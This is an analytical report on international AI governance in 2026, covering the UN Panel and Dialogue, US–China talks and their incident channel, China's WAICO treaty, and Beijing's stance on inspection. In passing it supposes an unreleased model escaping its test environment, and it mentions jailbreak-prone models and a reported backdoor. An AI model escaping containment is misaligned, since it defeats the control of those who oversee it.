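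Under the resolution, the Panel's reports must be relevant to policy but may not prescribe it. The co-chairs have kept strictly to this. Tanner and colleagues write that they deliberately made no policy recommendations in the first report because this would politicise the Panel's handling of evidence. They did note that governments need scientific evidence to act on, but that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late. According to the report, the length of software task that AI agents can complete doubles roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. The members also put the American share of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers at about 75% and the Chinese share at about 15%.

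If the United States and China inspected only each other's largest installations, they would cover roughly nine-tenths of the computing power on the Panel's list. A UN inspectorate without American consent would miss three-quarters of it.

The Panel synthesises existing research. It cannot carry out inspections and has no right to demand a company's unpublished test results, so its members depend on what developers and governments choose to disclose. This is a serious limitation because the most capable models are often unreleased.

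All 193 member states could attend the Dialogue's first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, alongside companies, scientists and campaigners. The Dialogue's co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, had received more than 1,500 written submissions over the previous six months. Discussions covered the opportunities of AI, the divide between rich and poor countries, safety, and human rights and oversight. Governments were the only group to rank help with building capacity as their top priority, while most other groups put safety first.

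The United States sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, who spoke about adopting AI, economic growth and deployment that preserves liberty. The EU's representative asked for a credible and independent scientific baseline and warned of a race to the bottom.

According to the Chinese government's account, its delegation had already advocated the UN as the main channel for AI governance in bilateral talks with the United States in 2024. During the same week in July, at a separate Geneva summit run by the UN's telecommunications agency, the state think tank CAICT launched an initiative inviting organisations around the world to pool their resources for evaluating and benchmarking models. The initiative is open to any interested organisation, but it gives nobody the right to test a model whose developer objects.

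The Dialogue has no more power than the Panel, because the General Assembly cannot bind states and could not give the Dialogue that power. Participants in a July discussion at the Brookings Institution pointed out that the Panel has a three-year remit, while the Dialogue has a mandate to meet only once more, in New York in May 2027. Some thought the Geneva meeting had given developing countries their first real chance to shape the subject, while others found the discussion there abstract. One suggested that the UN could coordinate existing institutions.

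They also doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much in September unless the United States and China cooperated on specific matters, such as how to respond when someone misuses an open-weight model. By then the two governments were preparing for bilateral talks.

### Washington and Beijing, May to November 2026

The first official round of talks, in Geneva in 2024, went badly. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese sent foreign policy specialists who wanted relief from export controls. Later that year Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. After Trump returned to office, the planned second round never took place.

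Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Four days later the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, announced that the two presidents had agreed to a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He did not give an agenda or a date, or say who would take part.

The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was more specific, speaking of a "protocol" on best practices that would keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) interprets this as a way to avoid constraining either state, since both can agree that terrorists and criminals are a threat. Bessent also said that Washington would put "U.S. best practices and U.S. values" into AI models and then spread them worldwide, an ambition the paper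 treats as a contest over who writes the norms.

AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* collects several Chinese responses that help show how much checking Chinese experts would welcome. Cai Cuihong, also of Fudan, wanted the two sides to exchange incident reports and methods for evaluating models and attacking them to find weaknesses, but said that China would not accept being drawn into "compliance frameworks defined unilaterally by the US". Xiao Qian called a sweeping framework unrealistic and preferred technical exchanges on evaluation, exercises simulating AI emergencies, and talks on terminology.

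Some American experts wanted equally limited talks. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, argued for a modest exchange of technical practices, with no negotiation and nothing resembling an arms control agreement. They wanted to keep export controls, open-source policy and access to American models out of the talks. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, predicted that Beijing would not negotiate on AI safety in good faith, and recommended a narrow dialogue along with maximum pressure through export controls.

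If McGuire is right about Beijing's intentions, an exchange of best practices will achieve little, because each side has to trust the other's account. His premise supports commitments that outsiders can check. It might also explain why he expects so little from talks, since a government acting in bad faith would resist those checks too.

Shortly before Xi travelled to the United States in late September, Kimmel, a former American diplomat, noted in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that details were still scarce. Kimmel recalled that earlier talks had turned into airings of grievances or had failed because of unrelated disputes. This time both governments published an outcome. China's version is the seventh of eight items in the foreign ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), and the American version is in the White House's fact sheet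 on the visit. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

The American and Chinese texts match closely. Both announce a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a bilateral communication channel for incidents. The American text schedules the next exchange "by" November, while the Chinese text has "in" November. The Americans also replaced "AI" with "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese ministry's English text still uses "AI".

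Neither government committed to reporting anything in particular. Berkowitz observes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what one side would tell the other. Settling this could take a while. Even within the United States, New York and California have had to coordinate their definitions of an AI incident, according to Tanner and colleagues.

Commentators compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, which leaders could use to explain themselves in a crisis. A closer parallel may be the convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. In 1986 the Soviet Union kept quiet about Chernobyl until staff at a Swedish power station detected the fallout. States concluded the convention within months, and China joined it the following year. Member governments know that their neighbours' instruments may detect an accident they don't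 report.

If an unreleased model escaped from its test environment in one country and engineers stopped it before it reached the internet, the other country's government would learn only what the first chose to report. If a model attacked outsiders, the victims might notice. The channel could therefore help the two governments manage incidents that are already visible, but do much less about those a government would prefer to hide. ThePrint reported before the summit that Samm Sacks thought a channel for sharing observations and jointly monitoring incidents would be an important starting point. The published texts cover the channel but not joint monitoring.

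The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) has one sentence on AI, in which Xi said the two countries should coordinate more closely to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always stays under human control. Xinhua did not report whether officials had held the November exchange. Trump used the summit to oppose global regulation that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

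On his return, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports his remarks. Neither leader's published remarks contain all of this. Xinhua's report of the meeting does not mention the agreement, though Xi's sentence about human control is compatible with it.

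Such a promise would be unusually hard to check. A satellite can show that a missile has left its silo, but nobody outside the command post can see whether an officer weighed the computer's recommendation or approved it without reading it. The two governments could discuss their procedures, which might reassure their generals a little, but neither has announced plans to do so.

So the two governments agreed on no verification at any of the three meetings. The dispute over chips that had spoiled the 2024 talks continued during the new ones. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department took steps to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Beijing sees export controls as a sign that American concern about AI safety has a commercial motive. An American official could reply that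 Washington has to limit chips because it cannot inspect how China uses them. A working inspection system would remove that reason for the controls, but not the wish to stay ahead.

### Which jobs anyone does

The table compares the body that the scientists proposed in Venice with the three forums that now exist.

| Job | Venice body (proposed) | UN Panel | UN Dialogue | US–China talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
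| Assess the science | Updates a list of proven practices | Yes, every year | Discusses the Panel's report | Exchange of views on risks |
| Convene | National safety authorities | No | All UN members, with companies and civil society | The two governments |
| Set standards | Minimum measures at once, verification standards later | No | No | None so far |
| Keep a register | Sees that each state keeps its own | No | No | No |
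| Inspect | Audits of regulations, perhaps verification later | No | No | No |
| Impose penalties | Members could restrict access to their markets | No | No | No |

The incident channel is closest to a register, since one government would give another information, but it does not fit that row neatly because each would decide case by case whether to do so.

The Panel and the talks might still help governments agree on what is dangerous and get used to discussing it, which they have to do before they can inspect anything. The IAEA began work in 1957 but acquired its most important inspection powers only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The nuclear powers had more than a decade between those two dates, but AI is moving faster. The Panel's figures imply that the length of task AI agents can handle would grow at least thirtyfold in three years.

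### What supporting the UN means

Chinese officials and several of the scientists support the UN's work on AI. Two Chinese experts, Zeng Yi and the legal scholar Zhang Linghan, sat on the UN advisory body that recommended both the Panel and the Dialogue in 2024. The advisers saw these as a sensible start and decided not to propose an international AI agency for the time being. But they said that if the risks became more serious and more concentrated, states might need an institution with powers of monitoring, verification and enforcement. Such an institution would resemble the Venice body.

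Chinese officials have not gone that far. When they call the UN the main channel, they mean that every state should help make the rules, rather than a group led by Washington. The scientists at Venice were concerned with how to verify that states and companies were following the rules. A UN agency with inspectors would in principle satisfy both groups, but a UN forum without inspectors would satisfy only the officials.

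Chinese experts do not all accept the official answer either. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a government-linked think tank, wrote in May that only China and the United States have the capacity, resources and convening power to lead the world towards an effective framework. Cai, by contrast, insisted that AI governance must not become a closed club of a few technological powers. Sun Chenghao, of Fu Ying's centre at Tsinghua, offered a way to combine the two views. He wanted Beijing and Washington to build on their agreement about human control of nuclear weapons by working out more detailed measures between themselves and extending it to the other nuclear powers and the UN.

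In 2026 Beijing discussed incidents directly with Washington and used the UN only for general principles. The bilateral texts do not mention the UN. This division is consistent with Beijing's official position as long as the two governments do not make rules for anyone else, and so far they have not.

China's support for the Panel is weak evidence of what it would accept from inspectors, because the Panel cannot ask governments for anything they have not already published. The review of the Global Digital Compact, which coincides with the Dialogue's last scheduled session in May 2027, will be more informative. Member states will have to decide what follows the Dialogue, and any of them could propose giving its successor a standing secretariat, a duty for states to report their largest training runs, or a link to the national testing bodies. China could support a secretariat without changing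 any of its positions. The other two proposals would require it to give a UN body information about Chinese models that it now gives no one abroad.

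## The World AI Cooperation Organization

Twenty-nine states signed a treaty in Shanghai to create the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), nine days after the UN's Global Dialogue closed in Geneva. The treaty is the only one among the Chinese texts, so it is the best place to look for an official counterpart to the registration and checks that the IDAIS signatories wanted.

### From a speech to a treaty

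Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation on 26 July 2025. According to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*, the vice foreign minister Ma Zhaoxu said it would begin with technical and ethical guidelines and be open to any government. Xi Jinping took up the proposal at the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in South Korea that November. Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that officials told a press conference in Beijing on 17 June 2026 that they were speeding up the preparations. The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) presented the plan as an answer to developing countries' calls to close the digital divide, a shift in emphasis from writing guidelines to helping poorer countries catch up.

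Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China on 16 July 2026, and Xi announced the new organization at the World AI Conference the next day. Eight more governments signed on 30 and 31 July. The Beijing news site Qianlong lists them as Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said on 9 November that there were 38 founding members, Yicai reported, but he did not name the latest to join.

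SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, lists the first 37 signatories by region, with 16 in Asia (including Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. They include Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa and Kenya, but not the United States, Britain, Japan, India or any member of the European Union. SESEC also cites a Chinese estimate that the 37 cover nearly half of the world's territory and population, though China alone has more than two-fifths of those people. China is also the only signatory whose companies train models near the frontier.

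China's legislature ratified the Agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), and Guo said that China was the first state to do so. Russia was second. The broadcaster Vesti reported on 18 November that Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin had signed a decree accepting the Agreement. The Russian foreign ministry must now notify Beijing. The Agreement takes effect after three ratifications. At the start of December no third was publicly known, so WAICO did not yet legally exist.

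SESEC noted after the July signings that the organisation was still finalising who would run it and how, and in November Guo was still talking about preparations. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev of Kazakhstan has offered to host the first meeting in Astana, according to the Kazakh newspaper Ak Zhaiyk. He also wants to host a regional office for Central Asia, Caixin Global reported.

### What members signed

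The fullest analysis of the Agreement is by Konstantinos Magliveras, professor of public international law at the University of the Aegean, who goes through most of its important articles in a post on an international law blog.

Article 2 gives the organisation four purposes. Members are to develop AI that puts people first and is available to all, to cooperate in an open and non-discriminatory environment, and to narrow the AI divide by widening access to technology. The fourth purpose is to "collectively address AI risks, challenges and impacts" while promoting safe and trustworthy AI.

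Article 3 lists six functions, and the first is a platform that matches supply and demand among members. A Zambian ministry that wanted software to spot crop disease might use it to find a company that sells it. Members would also cooperate on building capacity, on research and on open-source software. They would align their development strategies, governance rules and technical standards, and share good practice. Finally, WAICO would promote global governance in line with the UN's work and cooperate with other international organisations.

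Addressing risk is one of the organization's purposes, but none of its six functions is specifically about risk. The closest is aligning rules and standards, which could include safety tests if the members wanted them.

Article 3 also confines WAICO to civilian AI, but civilian and military uses are hard to separate when a hospital and an army can use the same general-purpose model. If members ever wanted to discuss large data centres, a government could keep one off the agenda by calling it military. Nuclear inspectors face a similar difficulty. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a state take uranium out of ordinary inspections to fuel a submarine, though there is at least a procedure for this exception. Brazil, one of WAICO's founders, opened talks with the International Atomic Energy Agency in 2022 about how to apply it to its planned submarine. Confining WAICO to civilian AI also excludes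 human involvement in military decisions, on which Xi and Trump reportedly agreed in Shenzhen.

Articles 5 and 6 create two organs: a Council of the member states, which makes decisions, and a Secretariat, which carries them out. The Council meets in plenary session each year and elects a chairperson with regard to fair geographical distribution. Magliveras points out that the drafters did not define the chairperson's powers, so the Council will presumably do so in its rules of procedure. The Council can also set up subsidiary bodies and working groups. The organization has no scientific panel or inspectorate, but the Council could easily create a working group of scientists, which could include people such as Andrew Yao or Xue Lan.

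Under Article 9, each member pays an annual contribution on a scale set by the Council. The scale follows that of the Universal Postal Union, the UN's agency for mail, which has ten classes and an extra one for the least developed countries. The Council may also consider a country's level of development and ability to pay. Magliveras finds the choice of the postal model hard to explain. It may have spared the drafters an argument over how much each member should pay.

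WAICO may also accept money from other governments, international organisations, companies and individuals, and earn revenue from cooperative projects. The Council must approve each outside contribution, which must not distort the organisation's purposes. SESEC's summary of the observer rules mentions only non-member states and intergovernmental bodies, so a cloud company could apparently pay for a WAICO programme on cloud standards but not attend as an observer. This arrangement would be a weakness in an inspectorate but matters less for a body that trains officials.

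Any state may join the organization if the Council approves. Article 10 sets no other conditions, so even a country with no AI law is eligible. By contrast, the 2024 Venice statement called for making access to markets depend on compliance with global standards. Under Article 17, a member can leave by giving at least a year's written notice, but it must still pay what it owes.

### How the Council votes

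Article 7 requires two-thirds of all members to be present before the Council can decide anything. Members must first try to reach consensus. If they fail "after every effort has been exhausted", two-thirds of the members present and voting can make the decision.

Magliveras calculates that 13 votes would be enough to pass a decision with 29 members, but the minimum is 14 if everyone present votes. Two-thirds of 29 is 19.3, so the quorum is 20, and two-thirds of 20 is 13.3, which rounds up to 14. The table gives the same calculation for three sizes of membership.

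| Members | Quorum | Votes needed if only the quorum attends | Votes needed if all attend | "No" votes that block a decision if all attend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (the minimum) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 (first signatories) | 20 | 14 | 20 | 10 |
| 38 (November 2026) | 26 | 18 | 26 | 13 |

These figures assume that no state abstains. In the UN General Assembly, abstaining states do not count as voting, and if the Council adopts the same reading, fewer votes are enough. If one of the 20 abstained, 13 of the remaining 19 would be just over two-thirds, and Magliveras's figure would be correct. If half of a bare quorum of 26 abstained, nine states could decide for all 38.

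He also warns that with three members a single vote could carry a decision. Again this is true only if the other government present abstains, because if both vote, they must agree to reach two-thirds. But his underlying worry is sound, because when the third ratification arrives, China, Russia and one other state will make up the whole Council. China and Russia together would be a quorum and a two-thirds majority, so they could adopt the rules of procedure, the financial regulations and the first scale of contributions before Brazil or Indonesia had a vote. Later members could change these by the same majority, but the Secretariat would already have been working under them for some time.

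Once most signatories have ratified, the voting rule gives China no advantage. China has one vote and no veto, and with 38 members present any 13 can block a proposal. At the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China founded in Beijing a decade earlier, votes depend largely on capital, and China holds about a quarter of them, enough to block the most important decisions. China did not ask for similar voting power at WAICO. Its influence will come from hosting the Secretariat and from knowing more about AI than almost every other Council member. It will probably also pay a large share of the costs.

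### Registration, incident reports and checks

No article that Magliveras describes obliges a member to register a model, report an incident or accept checks on its companies. He does not discuss every article, but his account is detailed enough to explain the finances of the postal union, so he would probably have mentioned an inspection clause. The Chinese foreign ministry's summary of the treaty in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) does not mention such duties either. The only definite obligation in Magliveras's account is to pay the annual contribution.

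The matching platform is the closest thing to a register, since suppliers would presumably have to describe what they offer. But it would list only products that companies want to sell. A developer that kept its strongest model in-house would have no reason to list it, yet the Oxford signatories wanted such models registered, and China's own filing system does not cover them.

It is doubtful that the Council could add such duties later without a new treaty, although Magliveras thinks WAICO could produce binding rules without one, in the form of principles and guidelines. An international organisation can normally bind its members only where they have given it the power to do so, and the functions in Article 3 are to align, coordinate, promote and share. By contrast, the World Health Organization's constitution allows its health assembly to adopt regulations on the spread of disease, which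 bind every member that does not object within a set time. Magliveras reports no comparable clause in the WAICO Agreement.

The Council could still do a good deal by recommendation. It could publish a standard form for registering models that members might copy into their own laws, or set up a working group to run shared safety tests on models that members volunteered. Members would probably have to amend the Agreement or write a separate protocol to create a duty to report or admit inspectors, and a protocol would bind only the states that joined it. In 1956, the founders of the International Atomic Energy Agency made such duties easier to add later by including safeguards, the agency's term for its checks on nuclear material, among its functions. WAICO's founders did not include a comparable function for AI.

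Suppose that in 2028 Brazil proposed that members declare every training run above 10^26 operations. With all 38 members present, 26 votes would pass this as a recommendation even if China voted against it, but China could ignore the recommendation without legal consequences. It would also be odd for the other members to propose this, because nearly all the companies affected would be Chinese and most members would want training and technology from China.

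Malaysia, a founding member of WAICO, has become one of Asia's main locations for new data centres, and Chinese companies rent computing power abroad. If members ever agreed to declare large training runs to a register, Malaysian records could reveal some that took place outside China. But the register would not cover computing power in the United States unless Washington joined.

### Outside the UN, in the UN's language

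Although Beijing insists on a role for the United Nations, WAICO is outside the UN system. It does not report to the General Assembly and has no agreement with the UN like the World Health Organization's. The Chinese foreign ministry calls WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, but any group of states can write that commitment into a treaty.

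The drafters did try to connect WAICO to the UN. Magliveras summarises Article 3 as committing WAICO to promote convergence with the process "within the U.N. framework", and SESEC lists support for the UN as the last of the organisation's three work priorities. WAICO's members could later seek a formal agreement with the UN. The International Organization for Migration joined the UN system this way in 2016, after working outside it for 65 years.

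Chinese officials defend WAICO on development grounds. When Wang Yi met the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, in Shanghai on 17 July, he said WAICO would help developing countries keep up with AI and prevent a new divide, and that China was ready to coordinate more closely with the UN. According to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat meets UN secretary-general* (2026), Guterres replied that the emphasis on inclusiveness and security matched the UN's own goals and that the UN was ready to support the new body.

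This is the host's account of a courtesy meeting, so it is weaker evidence of what Guterres thinks than his speech that day. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him as calling WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative. He also said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies" and that every nation needs a seat at the table. WAICO is open to every nation, but the states with most of the world's advanced AI have not joined. His remark supports the UN as much as it supports WAICO.

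Caixin Global reports that Guterres also called for mutually recognised governance standards, based on international law and covering model testing, risk identification and liability. The Agreement contains no such standards, but WAICO could work on them under its mandate to align technical standards. Guterres's support will not commit the UN for long, because his term ends on 31 December.

Magliveras is more critical of the UN. He thinks its AI initiatives cannot produce binding law, and that newcomers will therefore try to take over a role it should have played. He asks how the Global Dialogue could leave WAICO out if WAICO wrote binding rules, but the argument depends on a power that WAICO probably lacks. He more plausibly expects few Western members. His reason, that the EU already has its own AI law, does not explain much, because nothing in his account of the Agreement conflicts with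 that law. It is more likely that European governments will stay away because they do not want to join a Chinese-led body.

Beijing can fairly reply that WAICO is not one of the "exclusive groups" it complains about, since any state may apply, and that 193 states would have taken years to agree on such an organisation. Speed is probably the best practical argument for WAICO, as the signing came less than a year after the first speech. But that speed came from leaving out the governments most likely to disagree, including the United States, whose companies lead the field.

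### Aid programme or standards body

For *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), CEIAS, a research institute on Asia in Bratislava, asked three experts what WAICO was for. Two of them gave different answers.

Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a group that defends freedom of expression, sees WAICO as part of a Chinese effort to build parallel institutions based on cyber sovereignty, which in his view means deference to state control of information. He thinks WAICO can serve China's aims without replacing existing forums. It only needs to train officials, convene governments and set technical standards, because members can then promote Chinese approaches in the forums that matter more. He was alarmed that Serbia, a European state, was among the founders, but he called China's bid for leadership more aspirational than effective for now.

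On the evidence so far, Veronika Blablová of CEIAS sees WAICO as an umbrella for AI projects that China already runs with individual countries, rather than mainly a body for writing norms. Xi's announcements in July support her view. China will provide 5,000 training places over five years, set up cooperation centres with regional blocs such as the African Union and ASEAN, and deploy its weather-warning system in 30 countries. In November Guo again described the organisation's focus as practical cooperation and capacity building.

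Like Caster, Blablová expects Chinese norms to spread, but more through infrastructure and models than through documents. She adds that WAICO may give China a standing group of supporters at the UN. Thirty-eight states are about a fifth of the General Assembly, too few to pass a resolution, but they could hold up a text they disliked in a forum that works by consensus, such as the one Beijing prefers.

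A Kenyan regulator with no testing laboratory might want to examine chatbots before they go on sale. If WAICO offered a ready-made test and trained the staff to run it, the regulator would probably accept. Chinese experts would most likely write the first version, since few other members could, and it might resemble the tests used in China's own filing system, which mostly cover political and social content. An American company would then have to pass this test to sell its chatbot in Kenya, which would have adopted a Chinese standard without anyone voting for it.

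Safety testing could spread by the same route. Blablová cites studies in which some leading Chinese models were easier to jailbreak (trick into ignoring their safeguards) than comparable Western ones, and she suggests that WAICO could make AI safer worldwide by encouraging more rigorous testing of Chinese models and others. China might accept requests for such testing more readily from customers in Africa than from Washington. There is no sign yet that anyone in Shanghai is planning such an effort.

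Much depends on whether members treat WAICO as a bloc, and Kazakhstan does not. Its minister for AI, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the AI Opportunity Partnership in Washington in June, according to Kazakhstanskaya Pravda's *Казахстан присоединился к AI Opportunity Partnership* (2026), and signed the WAICO Agreement in Shanghai in July. A government that takes offers from both sides can compare their standards before adopting either. SESEC leaves open whether WAICO will be genuinely pluralist or will spread Chinese standards, and notes that most members have limited technical abilities. Those members would find it harder to compare standards.

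Blablová also explains why they might lean towards China anyway. American policy on access to the best models changed several times in 2026, and a ministry building a service on a model needs to know it will still have the model next year. Chinese companies that publish their weights can offer that assurance, whatever one thinks of the tests.

### The jobs side by side

The table compares WAICO with the body the scientists proposed in Venice, the two UN organs and the US–China talks. Incident reports have their own row.

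| Job | Venice body (proposed) | UN Panel and Dialogue | US–China talks | WAICO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess the science | Updates a list of proven practices | The Panel's yearly report | Exchange of views on risks | No organ for it |
| Convene governments | National AI safety authorities | All 193 UN members | Two governments | 38 signatories, once they ratify |
| Set standards | Minimum measures at once, verification standards later | No | None so far | Has a mandate to align them; none so far |
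| Receive incident reports | National authorities set up a system | No | Channel agreed, contents undefined | No |
| Keep a register | Sees that each state keeps its own | No | No | No |
| Inspect | Audits of regulations, perhaps verification later | No | No | No |
| Impose penalties | Members could restrict access to their markets | No | No | No |

Every body in the table has an entry for convening governments, but only the one that has not been created has entries in the last three rows. WAICO also has a mandate on standards, which the UN organs and the bilateral talks lack. The table does not cover WAICO's main work, helping poorer countries to use AI.

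China is the only government that takes part in all three existing arrangements, so it could carry a text from one to another. For instance, if Beijing and Washington agreed on what counts as an AI incident, China could offer the definition to WAICO's members as a common reporting form and take it to the Dialogue's session in New York in May 2027. Neither WAICO nor the Dialogue would need new powers for that.

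## Why intrusive verification is missing from Beijing's proposals

No Chinese official is known to have explained why Beijing's proposals leave out foreign inspection of AI developers. Any explanation is therefore an inference from Beijing's behavior in other fields, Chinese scholars' writing, and the circumstances in which officials drafted the proposals.

Six explanations are plausible, and several could be true together, but they have different consequences. Better cryptography might change Beijing's mind if it mainly fears for its companies' secrets, but would make no difference if it fears that a treaty would lock in an American lead. For each explanation, the table gives an observation that would count against it.

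| Explanation | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Sovereignty rules out inspection | China admits foreign inspectors under other treaties |
| Inspection would expose model weights, chips and industrial secrets | Officials are silent even about checks that expose none of these |
| Checks would freeze China's lag or help Washington enforce export controls | Officials stay silent after Chinese developers catch up and the controls ease |
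| The United States offers nothing to verify | Officials were silent before Washington rejected global AI governance, or stay silent after it makes an offer |
| The methods are immature | Beijing asks for verification in fields where the methods are no better |
| Officials are leaving the subject to Track II until a negotiation is near | A negotiation on a specific limit opens, and China brings no ideas about checking it |

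### Sovereignty and China's record with inspectors

The sovereignty explanation is the easiest to test, because China has decades of experience with foreign inspectors. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends teams to chemical plants to check governments' declarations. *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a white paper from the State Council Information Office, reports that China had received 701 on-site inspections by the end of 2024, more than any other member. Of these, 508 were at civilian industrial sites, about 18 a year since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs put the total at 710 by March 2025. That July, China (2025) told the OPCW's Executive Council that it also pays over 20% of the organisation's budget.

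The other inspections include visits to sites where the Japanese army abandoned chemical weapons during the Second World War. Japan has missed four deadlines for destroying them, and the white paper calls for the OPCW to strengthen its "political review, supervision, and verification" of the work. Chinese officials readily speak of verification when another country has the obligation.

China has also criticized how the OPCW works. *Upholding Multilateralism, Solidarity and Cooperation at the OPCW* (2025), its position paper for the annual conference, called for reform of the industry inspection mechanism but did not propose ending inspections. China is the most inspected member and may simply want fewer visits. The paper also objected that members increasingly settle disputes by voting instead of by consensus. In 2018 China voted against letting the OPCW identify who was responsible for chemical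 attacks in Syria. It seems to accept routine inspections more readily than investigations that assign blame.

Beijing asks for more verification of the ban on biological weapons than exists now. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, and in 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have created some. In the white paper, Chinese officials call for a "legally binding protocol with an effective verification mechanism". They also support an "internationally verifiable" treaty against producing nuclear material for weapons. That support has little practical effect on China for now, since the conference that would negotiate the treaty has been deadlocked for most of the past three decades. China is the only one of the five recognised nuclear powers that has not announced a halt to such production.

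China's position on the nuclear test ban is more ambiguous. It signed the treaty in 1996 but has not ratified it. The Arms Control Association lists nine states, including China and the United States, that must still ratify the treaty before it can take effect. The US Senate failed to approve it in 1999, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The treaty's inspectors cannot begin work until it takes effect, so China's signature has not yet obliged it to admit any. China does host stations that monitor for nuclear explosions, the latest of them certified in Kunming in August 2025. During the negotiations China pressed for a high threshold for approving inspections. The final text requires 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's council to approve each one, so a rival with a few allies could not send inspectors to China on its own.

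Beijing is most guarded about its own nuclear forces. In the white paper, officials argue that each state should decide on nuclear transparency voluntarily, "in accordance with their national conditions", and that transparency about intentions and policies matters most at present. The Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025) calls the white paper the most definitive Chinese statement on nuclear weapons in some 20 years, but finds that it gives only limited insight into the reasons for China's large build-up. The Shanghai Declaration on AI also uses the phrase "national conditions" to describe how countries should write their AI laws.

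This record rules out sovereignty as a general objection to inspection. Sovereignty might still be an objection to inspecting AI if officials class AI with missiles rather than chemicals. The white paper suggests they do, since its section on AI covers only military uses. It calls for an international mechanism and a governance framework but does not mention verification.

AI is likely to be harder for other reasons too. Chemical inspectors check that factories are not making weapons that every member has given up, but no country has given up frontier models. The OPCW has 193 members and inspects plants in many of them, so its visits to Chinese factories are not American visits. An AI agreement would probably start with only China and the United States, and the inspectors in Hangzhou would be Americans or people Washington trusted.

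Chinese diplomats have bad memories of an American accusation in 1993, which may help explain why Beijing prefers inspectors whom no single rival can send. Washington claimed that the Chinese container ship Yinhe was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship spent weeks at sea before Saudi inspectors, with American advisers, searched it and found none. The United States did not apologise. Beijing still ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention four years later, so the incident did not turn it against inspection.

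### Weights, chips and industrial secrets

The convention lets a chemical company shroud equipment and remove papers before inspectors arrive. Inspectors may still learn something about the company's processes, but they cannot take the factory. A frontier model fits on a disk, so an inspector or hacker who copied the weights would have the product itself.

This fear also exists outside China. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a treaty led by the United States and China, and list the leak of sensitive information among its drawbacks. Their plan shows how much access strict verification might need. Inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to AI chips, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities.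 Many university laboratories would need to register their machines.

Chinese developers also have secrets that an American inspector would find especially useful. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, found that Chinese laboratories still train frontier models largely on advanced Nvidia hardware accessed through partners abroad. Practitioners told them that Huawei's chips were about two generations behind the leading ones. An inspector who asked which chips had trained a model, and where, would learn which suppliers Washington might want to cut off.

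Inspecting training data would be just as awkward. After Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, Americans argued over whether Chinese firms had distilled American models, which means training a model on another's outputs. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, recounts the dispute and adds that a Chinese government database reported a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude and that Alibaba then barred its staff from using Claude. Logs that let an inspector confirm the size of a training run might also show whether the model was distilled, and even a company that had done nothing wrong could fear how a hostile official would read them.

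Secrecy cannot be the whole explanation, though. Several leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so those models' most valuable secret is already public. This may not last. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle* says that Washington restricts access to its strongest models and that Beijing is moving the same way. The more both governments treat models as strategic assets, the better the secrecy explanation will fit.

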